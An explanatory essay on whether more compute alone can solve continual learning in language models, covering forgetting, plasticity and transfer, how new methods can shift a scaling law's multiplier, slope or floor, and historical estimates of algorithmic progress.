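# Scaling laws for continual learning: whether more compute is enough or new methods change the slope

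## What continual learning is, and what it would mean for compute to solve it

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep gaining skills and knowledge throughout its use, without losing what it already has. The language models behind today's AI assistants have very little of it. For example, an assistant that helps someone run a small accounts office for six months takes corrections well within a working session. Once told that one supplier always invoices in euros, it gets the rest of that supplier's invoices right. But the next session starts with none of that experience, so unless somebody wrote the point down, the assistant can make the same mistake in month six as on the first day. By then, a human hire would be about to become net productive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, repeats a common remark that this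 takes employees six months or more.

The cause is how developers build these systems. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight (or parameter), that sets how strongly one unit influences another. During training, an algorithm feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After release, the weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the news site Transformer, points out that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

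The context changes during a session as instructions, documents, user messages and model replies are added to the model's current input. Models adapt to this material, often from a handful of examples, which is called in-context learning. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, whereas a weight update persists after the session ends.

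Some AI products use notes to carry information from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding assistant, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window, then loads instructions the user wrote and notes the model wrote for itself. A product could instead keep everything in the context window, but the window's size is limited. By the rough count in Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens (words or pieces of words) hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of it.

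Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish learning in the context, learning in an external store that persists between sessions, and learning in the weights. Not everyone counts all three as continual learning. Transformer's explainer reserves "learning" for weight updates, while *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents in professional work, counts changes to the weights, to the saved notes and skills, or to both. Under the narrow definition, a longer context can never produce continual learning, whatever an assistant can do after months of use. The broad definition leaves that possibility open, so it is more useful for asking what compute can achieve.

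### Four parts of the gap

The distance between the assistant and the human hire has four parts, and each has its own test.

1. Retention: after the system learns something new, does it still do the old things as well as before?
2. Plasticity: after long training, does it learn new material as fast as it did when fresh?
3. Transfer: does it learn a new task better for having learned the earlier ones?
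4. Sample efficiency on scarce real-world experience: how many real attempts does it need to reach a given standard?

Training a network on a second task overwrites weights that the first task relied on, and performance on the first drops sharply. Researchers described this failure of retention, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, measures forgetting as how far a system's performance on a task falls from its earlier peak. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires gains to survive delay and interference but also stay open to revision when the world changes. For example, an accounts assistant should stop using last year's tax rate once the rate changes.

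Loss of plasticity is the reverse of forgetting, in that old learning interferes with new learning. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define it as a decline in a model's ability to improve on new material under a fixed training budget. At intervals they copy the model, train the copy on a language that the main training never includes, record how quickly its error falls, and discard the copy. Using the same language each time matters because, if the tasks differed, a model might learn the fortieth more slowly than the first only because the fortieth was harder.

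Transfer is harder to measure because a model's score on a task combines two things that no standard metric separates. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what the model learns from the task's own data and what it carries over from earlier learning, which is called forward transfer. They estimate forward transfer by comparing runs that have the same number of examples from the new task, with and without help from old data, and converting any gain into the number of extra examples that would have produced it. Backward transfer is the effect of new learning on old tasks, and it can be beneficial. For example, someone who learns how an audit works may become better at filing ordinary invoices.

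Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words between birth and adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but the low end of his range gives a ratio closer to fifty thousand. One objection is that people also take in many sights and sounds. Patel answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent in general.

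For the accounts assistant, the lifetime total matters less than how much it learns from each new experience on the job. A coding model can practise on a thousand identical copies of a software project, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election, and the result may come months after the action that caused it. A system has to learn that kind of work from a few unrepeatable attempts.

Transfer and sample efficiency overlap, since a learner that makes good use of what it already learned needs fewer new examples. But a system can pass either test and fail the other, because a transfer test compares it with a version of itself that lacks its history, while a sample efficiency test compares it with an outside standard, often a person.

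### Which problems remain

Researchers have studied forgetting more than the other parts of continual learning. By the 1990s they had set out the wider goal that earlier learning should make later learning easier, but the standard problem came to focus on forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical form of that problem, in which tasks arrive one after another, the old data become wholly or partly unavailable, and the model must fit the current task while keeping its total error over all tasks so far low. This objective does not reward a model for learning the next task faster. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) objected to an "almost exclusive focus on forgetting". In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* (2022), a computer scientist attributed this focus partly to habit, saying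 that students copy the set-up of earlier work and show minor gains on the same measurements.

Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field concentrated on the wrong problems. He says forgetting is often shallower than the scores suggest. Knowledge of an earlier task tends to survive in a network's inner layers, and the damage is concentrated near the output, so retraining the last layers recovers much of the skill. Common training techniques also reduce loss of plasticity. His main argument comes from how companies train language models today. They pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then train it in further stages on very different material, including fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. If each stage erased what the model learned in the one before, the procedure would fail, but it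 works. Lampinen credits much of this to model size and pretraining, whose effects the older research could not show because it used small networks and long lists of tasks.

Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the remaining problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any mathematician, yet they cannot reliably learn an entirely new domain as easily as that experience should allow. They often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for retaining that knowledge outside the context. Lampinen leaves the solution open. Combining existing methods (written notes, retrieval of old documents, and training the contents of a context back into the weights) may be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. Or models may need to be built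 without the sharp boundary between what they hold in context and what they hold in their weights, which animal brains do not have.

Training pipelines are good evidence that forgetting is manageable for a developer who can choose the data, mix in old material and rerun a stage that went wrong. An assistant updating itself on the job can do none of these things, and its sequence of new material has no planned end. Transformer's explainer is more pessimistic, claiming that forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago.

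His claim about transfer rests more on a general impression than on a measurement. Meng and colleagues give it some support, noting that studies on modern language-model benchmarks routinely report no forward transfer or negative transfer. But they also report that on one widely used suite of 15 tasks, giving a small model ten times more data from the task itself raised its accuracy by only 0.02 on average. Learning earlier tasks could hardly have helped more than that, so some of the missing transfer may be due to the tests.

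### What to plot against compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute (the total arithmetic done in training), its number of parameters or the amount of data it was trained on. Researchers train a series of models with increasing compute, measure each model's error on text outside its training data, and fit a curve to the results. On logarithmic axes, the part of the error that compute can remove falls along a straight line, and the slope is the steepness of that line. The floor is the error that remains under a given method no matter how much compute a developer adds.

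All this works because researchers agree on what to plot for pretraining, the error in predicting the next token, but they have no agreed measure for continual learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) calls deciding what to measure a central challenge in evaluation. One option is the error on old data after new training, which captures retention. Another is how fast a model learns material it has never seen, which captures plasticity and much of transfer. A third is how much a system improves on the job, which is what the accounts office cares about.

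Measures of continual learning can rank methods differently. *Physical AI* cites a robotics benchmark, LIBERO, on which plain training on one task after another beat methods designed for lifelong learning at forward transfer but retained less. With more compute, one measure could rise while the other fell. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* proposed a combined score with weights that can be adjusted to suit the application, but the choice of weights then strongly affects which method scores best.

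Improvement on the job brings a trouble of its own, because a strong model may do well from the first day and learn nothing. *Continual Learning Exam* arranges its tasks as ladders of five related assignments, each of which an agent must pass to unlock the next, and reports the share of assignments passed. Taken alone, that share mixes what an agent learned on the way with what it could do already. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by running every system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once fresh each time. The difference is the gain:

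gain = score with experience − score without experience

They also divide the average gain by the room left for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the score without experience. Suppose a small model scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 60 with it, while a large model scores 70 and 85. The raw gain falls from 20 points to 15 as the model grows, but the gain as a share of the available room rises from a third to a half. Whether scale appears to hurt or help learning on the job therefore depends on which measure is used.

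Even with an agreed measure, researchers would still have to choose how many tasks to test and which kind of compute to scale. How well a model retains a task depends on how much it learns afterwards, so a result for ten tasks may not hold for ten thousand. "More compute" can mean a larger model trained before release, a longer context, or more training during use, and each would give a different scaling curve.

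### The competing answers

Compute would solve continual learning if present methods could pass all four tests, at a standard useful on a real job, through more spending alone and on a budget that somebody could meet. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen, and about what new methods would add if it does not. They give five main answers.

1. Compute alone suffices. Larger models, trained much as they are now, forget less, stay able to learn and need fewer examples, until the gap no longer matters.
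2. New methods save a constant factor of compute. A developer without them reaches the same result by spending, say, five times as much, and the factor is the same for small models and large ones.
3. New methods change the slope. Their advantage grows with scale, so that a developer who relies on the old ones needs five times the compute at one size and fifty times at a larger one.
4. New methods remove a floor. Under the old ones some part of the gap stays open at any budget, and only a different way of learning closes it.
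5. In-context learning makes lasting weight updates unnecessary. If a model can hold six months of work in its context, or in notes that it reads well, the experience never has to enter the weights.

Some of these answers are compatible. More compute might make long contexts good enough, in which case the first and last answers are both right. The answer may also differ across parts of the gap. Increasing model size could solve forgetting but barely improve sample efficiency. Distinguishing a constant saving from a change of slope requires measurements at several scales, since the two can look identical at any single size.

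## Three ways a new method can change a scaling law

A constant saving, a steeper slope and a lower floor each change a different term of one formula:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

The scaling law is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the model's error, also called its loss, and C is training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). E is the floor, the error that remains however much compute is used. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error. Doubling the compute divides the reducible error by 2^α, so it shrinks faster when the slope α is larger. A sets the height of the curve by scaling the reducible error equally at every level of compute.

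The formula describes the best result a developer can get at each compute budget. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) starts from a longer version, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOPs, so with a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. If the developer picks the best split at every budget, the last two terms combine into a single power of compute, C, with slope ab/(a+b).

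### The compute-equivalent gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old method and a new one using a function f(C), the compute-equivalent gain. The new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. If f(C) is 5, for example, the new method needs a fifth of the compute.

Suppose the new method follows its own law, with floor E′, height A′ and slope α′. Setting the two errors equal gives

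E′ + A′·(C/f)^(−α′) = E + A·C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = C·[(E − E′ + A·C^(−α)) / A′]^(1/α′)

**Constant multiplier.** If both methods have the same floor and slope, C cancels and f = (A/A′)^(1/α), a fixed number k. The exponent 1/α makes k very sensitive to small differences in error. With a slope of 0.05, a method that lowers the reducible error by 11% at every budget reaches the same error with a tenth of the compute.

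**Steeper slope.** If the floors are equal but the slopes differ,

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′)·C^(1−α/α′)

which grows with C whenever α′ is larger than α. If the new slope is twice the old one, f grows as the square root of C. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) puts this the other way round: the old method then needs quadratically more compute to keep up. A steeper method can also start out behind. Below C = (A′/A)^(1/(α′−α)) the gain is less than 1, so someone who tested only small models would reject the method that wins later.

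**Lower floor.** If E′ is below E, the old method's error levels off near E, while the new method reaches E with finite compute. The gain eventually grows in proportion to C. The old method can't reach a target below E on any budget, so the gain for such a target is infinite.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, which they could repeat as often as they liked. Training ever larger single models, with carefully tuned safeguards against memorising the data, gave an estimated floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of more and more separately trained 300-million-parameter models lowered the estimated floor to 3.34, or 3.27 once they tuned the models for use in large groups. A group of three already had a loss below 3.43. They extrapolated the single-model floor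 from only four model sizes, but it changed by at most 0.02 when they repeated the runs, much less than the gap between the methods.

More fresh text would also have helped, but with a fixed supply of text, the method determined the limit. The accounts assistant also has limited data, since it can learn from only one company's invoices.

### An illustrative example

The table compares three hypothetical new methods with an old method whose slope is 0.05. The first new method has a constant tenfold multiplier. The second has the same error as the old method at the starting budget, but a slope of 0.06. The third has the same starting error and slope as the old method, but its floor is lower by a tenth of the initial reducible error. For each method, the table gives the compute needed to bring the error closer to the old method's floor, as a multiple of the starting budget.

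| Error left above the old floor | Old method | Tenfold multiplier | Slope of 0.06 | Lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,050,000 | 105,000 | 104,000 | 184,000 |
| A quarter | 1.1×10^12 | 1.1×10^11 | 1.1×10^10 | 8.8×10^9 |
| An eighth | 1.2×10^18 | 1.2×10^17 | 1.1×10^15 | 6.1×10^13 |
| None | never | never | never | 6.7×10^20 |

The old method's first entry is 2^20 because halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. At the first halving, the multiplier and the steeper slope are practically tied, so a researcher who compared them only there would call both tenfold improvements. By the second halving, the steeper slope needs a tenth as much compute as the multiplier. The method with the lower floor looks the weakest of the three at first but is the best by the second halving.

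These huge numbers depend on the choice of slope. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a slope of 0.050 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to argue that returns to compute are extremely poor. That fit has no error floor. A 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has one, and Gundlach and colleagues report its slope as 0.154. At that slope, each halving of the error above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. Both fits can describe real training runs, because halving the total error is much harder than halving the error above a floor.

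The essay also claims that algorithmic progress has only lowered the constant in front and has left the scaling behaviour as poor as before. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this with evidence that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a steeper slope than its predecessor.

### From compute to years

If the largest training budgets grow g-fold each year, a constant multiplier k saves log k / log g years of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, so a tenfold multiplier saves about 1.4 years, however distant the target is.

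A steeper slope shortens the wait by a fixed fraction, 1 − α/α′, measured from a budget at which the two methods tie. In the example, that fraction is one sixth. The old method would take 8.6, 17.2 and 25.8 years to reach the first, second and third halvings. The steeper slope shortens those waits by 1.4, 2.9 and 4.3 years, and the lower floor shortens them by 1.1, 3.0 and 6.1 years. The old method cannot reach a target below its floor, however much compute becomes available.

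A constant g is a generous assumption over such long periods. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply, but Epoch AI expects their growth could slow once they hold a much larger share of it. At 2.5-fold growth, the same tenfold multiplier saves 2.5 years, and the old method's first halving takes 15 years instead of 8.6. So a better method saves more time when compute grows more slowly.

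### Telling the cases apart

A test at one budget is enough only if researchers already know that the gain is constant, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. Otherwise, they have to train a series of models with each method and check whether f stays constant.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) did this for several transformer variants, at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. Making the network deeper and narrower gave a gain of about 1.08 at every budget, which is a constant multiplier. Another variant also normalised the signal between blocks of layers and added extra layers partway through training. Its gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over that range, which corresponds to a slope about 4% steeper by the formula for equal floors.

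They then trained the growing network at eight times the largest budget used in the fit, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. This is a stronger test than a good fit to old points, although the standard transformer's loss in the comparison still came from its fitted curve. At 10^25 FLOPs, the scale of a modern training run, they project a 2.7-fold compute gain. That equals about seven months of progress if compute grows fivefold a year, less than half the time a constant tenfold multiplier saves. A change in slope isn't automatically important, since a small one takes a very long time to overtake a good multiplier.

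A rising gain also does not prove that one straight line has replaced another. Gundlach and colleagues analyze the switch from OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting compute between model size and data to the 2022 rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. Under the older rule, the errors from limited model size and limited data fall at different rates, so the curve bends. As compute increases, the advantage of the newer rule first shrinks and then grows. The gain could look flat if it were measured only at two budgets on either side of the low point, so more than two are needed.

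#### Tuning

The best settings for a method often change with model size. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If researchers tune the old method only at the smallest size, it falls further short of its best performance as size increases, and the new method appears to have a steeper slope. Poor tuning can also hide a new method's advantage. Chen and colleagues found that one of their variants had a better slope when they tuned each design separately, but not when they gave it the standard transformer's settings.

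A method's effect on the slope can depend on how it is tuned. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn measured errors into weight changes, on models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Several beat the standard optimizer, but some of the leads grew with scale and others shrank. For their own optimizer, moving one setting from 0.75 to 0.85 turned a shrinking lead into a growing one. The lead of another optimizer, Muon, shrank in their tests, but Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon saves about 40% at every scale once its settings are scaled correctly. Some reported changes of slope are probably due to differences in tuning.

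#### Slope or floor

A scaling-law fit has to include the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) finds that leaving it out can easily make a slope look less than half as steep as it is. But when the fit covers only a short range of compute budgets, the data barely constrain the floor's value.

On a plot of error against the logarithm of compute, the steepness at any point is α·(L − E). A steep slope (large α) above a high floor E can give the same product as a shallow slope above a low floor, so the two curves look alike locally. They differ only in curvature, which has a tiny effect over a short range of compute.

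Two invented laws make this concrete. Let r be compute as a multiple of the smallest budget tested:

L₁ = 1.7 + 1.0·r^(−0.100)

L₂ = 1.3 + 1.4·r^(−0.069)

Both laws begin at 2.70 and reach 2.49 when compute has grown tenfold. In between, they differ by at most about 0.002, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide, so data from this range could not show which law holds. At a million times the starting compute, the first law predicts 1.95 and the second 1.84. At around 77 million times, the second falls below 1.7, a level the first never reaches.

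Real studies have the same problem. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, has six points per system over about a tenfold range, and reports that the fitted floor trades off strongly against the fitted slope. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the floor the hardest parameter to estimate, because doing so requires a large model, a lot of data and long training together. Ho and colleagues mostly left the floor out of their analysis of more than 200 historical models because their data could not estimate it well. Their preferred version, with steady multipliers, explained about 91% of the variation in models held out of the fit, and versions with changing slopes did about as well, at 88 to 91%.

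The usual remedy is to assume that both methods have the same floor. Chen and colleagues estimate the floor on the standard transformer and use that value for every variant. This is reasonable for ordinary pretraining, since the floor is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of text itself, which no training method can change. But if a new method does lower the floor, assuming equal floors will hide this, and the change will appear in the fit as a steeper slope.

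This assumption is much weaker for continual learning. After a model trains on this month's invoices, its error on last month's depends both on how unpredictable invoices are and on the method, which may discard information that a better one would keep. So studies of forgetting and of learning on the job should fit each method's floor separately, which takes a wider range of compute budgets than most of them can run.

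Extrapolation is uncertain even from a well-measured slope. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between two fitted slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the error measured at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860.

### From loss to ability on the job

An office judges its assistant by finished work, and success rates do not follow a power law indefinitely because they cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves, as reward-based training continues, with an S-shaped curve:

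P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

P₀ is the starting pass rate and P_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Well past C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), so a new method can change this curve in the same three ways as a loss curve. Dividing C_mid by ten is equivalent to multiplying compute by ten at every scale, raising B steepens the slope, and raising P_max corresponds to lowering the floor on loss.

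The ceiling is as hard to measure as the floor. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most researchers have. The S-curve and a straight line in log compute both fitted the paper's training runs almost perfectly. The paper's predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute on mathematics, but less reliable on coding and planning.

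A small drop in the error rate can also make a large difference to the finished job. Suppose closing the monthly books takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If the assistant has an independent 2% chance of getting each step wrong, it closes the books correctly in 13% of months. With a 1% chance of error it succeeds in 37% of months, and with 0.5%, in 61%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* similarly argues that real-world impact may scale much better than technical measures do.

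A lower next-token loss could just as well bring little improvement on the job. The loss averages over all sorts of text, and the gain may come mostly from text unrelated to the job. It also measures prediction with the weights fixed, so a larger model could have a lower loss at release and still learn nothing lasting from a correction.

Forethought says that nobody has a clean function relating compute to compute-equivalent gain for performance on whole tasks, and that researchers have no agreed public measure of how well reward-based training generalises to unfamiliar tasks. Some evidence suggests that gains carry over. Chen and colleagues' largest model scored 0.387 on a set of standard language tests, against a forecast of 0.384. When Kim and colleagues applied their approach to further training in mathematics, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary further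 training on 73 billion. This is closer to continual learning because the models learned new material from less data, but the developers still chose the material and ran the training as a separate stage.

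## The historical record: which past algorithms changed the slope

The best-known estimate of progress in training methods treats it as a multiplier that grows steadily with time. Ho and colleagues took published results for 231 language models on standard test texts and fitted a scaling law in which a later publication date counts as extra parameters and extra data:

N_eff = N·e^(n·(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(d·(Y − Y₀))

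Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates of progress. The slopes never change, so each year's progress is a constant multiplier. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers cite for 2012–2023.

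The data show no gain that large, or even one of 10,000. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation and warn that some innovations may fade at larger scales while others help only there. Their equation could hardly have detected a gain that changes with scale in the most important case, the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory) to the transformer. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Ho and colleagues assumed that transformers lower the reducible error by a fixed proportion, which they estimated at 4.6%. This is equivalent to a 6.6-fold compute gain at 10^22 FLOPs and a 7.2-fold gain at 10^25, and the two are close because the proportion was fixed.

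The estimate also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author concedes that this is clearly false and that correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side instead of inferring progress from published models. In one set of experiments, called ablations, they swapped one component of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

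Most changes produced small gains. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the signal before each block of computation instead of after it. Using the optimizer Adam instead of plain gradient descent gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice between common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

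These gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate an early transformer, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the gains. They suspect that removing a part from a design built around it loses more efficiency than adding the part originally gained. If so, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers overstates progress. Even after they included generous published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and other changes they could not test, the total efficiency gain for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

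### The changes that grew with compute

To look for the missing gains, the researchers trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. After subtracting an assumed loss floor of 1.9, they fitted slopes of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

With equal floors, those slopes make the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grow as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The measured advantage grows at about that rate. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The slopes of the early and modern transformers differ much less. If that difference is real, it would raise the modern design's advantage by a factor of only 1.8 between 10^16 and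 10^22 FLOPs.

The other change whose benefit grew with compute was the switch from OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting a training budget to the 2022 rule. Under the older rule, training data D grows with compute C only as C^0.27, and the error from limited data falls as D^(−0.28). At very large budgets, the overall slope therefore approaches 0.076, about half that under the newer rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the 2022 formula instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers had followed the older rule.

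They then extended everything to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a log scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% | Small training runs, extrapolated |
| 2020 rule to 2022 rule | 3.7 | 16% | Calculation |
| All the rest | 2.6 | 12% | Ablations and one published estimate |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% | |

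The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two rows make up 88% of the total, and both depend on compute. At 10^16 FLOPs, the same innovations might give only about a 20-fold gain. Most of the benefit of the best new method appeared only as compute budgets grew, so better methods and more compute were not really separate sources of progress over this period.

A single change of architecture can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, describes a hypothetical field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and invents nothing afterward, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale by 2025. Ho and colleagues' method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years. Gundlach and colleagues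 give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers.

Forethought used an earlier version of these results to estimate how much efficiency would have risen without the growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with training budgets growing as they actually did, but it would have risen only 155-fold if budgets had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs. The transformer accounted for nearly all of that 155-fold gain.

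### How well the result holds up

The share of the total that comes from scale-dependent changes is a safer finding than the total itself. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract gives a total of 6,930 for 2012–2023, about twice the current figure, but the share is close to 90% in both versions. When they varied the gap between the slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total on a log scale. But when they did not also hold the error at a measured point fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

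This sensitivity comes from the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOPs, so applying the results to modern compute budgets means extrapolating by five or more orders of magnitude. It also warns against relying too much on one paper. The runs could establish that transformers scale better than LSTMs at small sizes, but not that the same trends continue at larger ones.

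The comparison also depends on how good the LSTM was. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, which seems fair, because two layers did worse at every size they tried and had a shallower slope. But they left out later LSTM designs, and they trained the LSTM by passing errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from a full 128-token sequence. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design but concede that a wider search might find settings that make LSTMs scale better. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a study with better settings nearly closed the gap.

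The assumed floor raises more doubt about the interpretation than about the total. Assuming values from 1.6 to 2.2 hardly changed the fitted slopes, and separate fits put every design's floor near 1.9. But all the runs ended far above that level, so a slightly higher floor for the LSTM would be hard to distinguish from a shallower slope, and either would favour the transformer at scale.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) as finding that the exponent changes little across network designs or optimizers, and several theoretical papers argue that the slope mainly reflects the data. But Gundlach and colleagues also cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling. Most of Gundlach and colleagues' own results fit the view that the slope changes little,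 since neither the optimizer nor the post-2017 improvements changed it much. The disagreement is about the change from LSTMs to transformers, where they and Droppo and Elibol, working in different domains, both found a steeper slope for transformers.

Better data could explain some of the historical gains instead. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest data gave a 12-fold compute gain and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The modest gain from recipes fits the ablations. But Patel and Han note that their models were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb more poor text. Forethought cites a paper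 in which filtering data becomes harmful at large enough budgets.

All these comparisons also omit the methods that made long contexts practical. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls these methods probably very important but can't quantify their effect. They would make almost no difference in tests on 128-token sequences, but they matter a great deal to an assistant that keeps months of work in its context.

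### Whether mixture-of-experts gains grow

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without a matching rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design, but used a constant gain of 2 based on published comparisons in which the gain was usually 2 or less. That figure accounts for most of the 2.6 in the "all the rest" row of their total.

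Forethought argues that the gain is larger and depends on scale. It cites one paper that reports a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs and another that reports a twentyfold gain at 10^20, with the gain growing with compute in both. The second paper's gain is almost three times as large at a hundredth of the compute, so even if both papers are right about the slope's direction, its size is far from settled.

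Part of the dispute is about what developers hold fixed as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer recipes, which adjust the number of sub-networks to the model's size, might have scale-dependent gains, but they consider these recipes outside the period they study. The advantage of using sub-networks could stay constant if their number is fixed but increase with scale if the recipe keeps adding more.

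Using the sevenfold gain instead of the twofold one would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. It would also mean that the way network designs scale had changed again since 2017, although the dense transformers in the ablations showed no such change. The evidence that the gain grows seems good enough to reject a constant twofold gain as the default, but not to choose an exponent.

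### A lower floor when data is scarce

None of these changes clearly lowered a floor. The best example of a lowered floor comes from experiments that limited the data instead of the compute. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text. With the usual training settings, the loss rose again instead of levelling off when they repeated the text too many times or made the model too large, because the model memorised its data. The best loss with these settings was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

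Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, fixed this and let larger models keep improving towards the single-model floor of 3.43. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. Increasing both the size of the models and the number averaged together gave an estimated floor of 3.17. That figure was extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many models at each of four sizes, then from those four limits to infinite size.

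When plotted against data, the same improvement looks instead like a roughly constant multiplier. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the best achievable loss for each method. All the curves had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and similar limits. At 200 million tokens, their best method was equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text, or 3.75 times if they counted only models they had actually trained. A method can therefore lower the best achievable loss on a fixed amount of data while saving only a constant factor for someone who can collect more.

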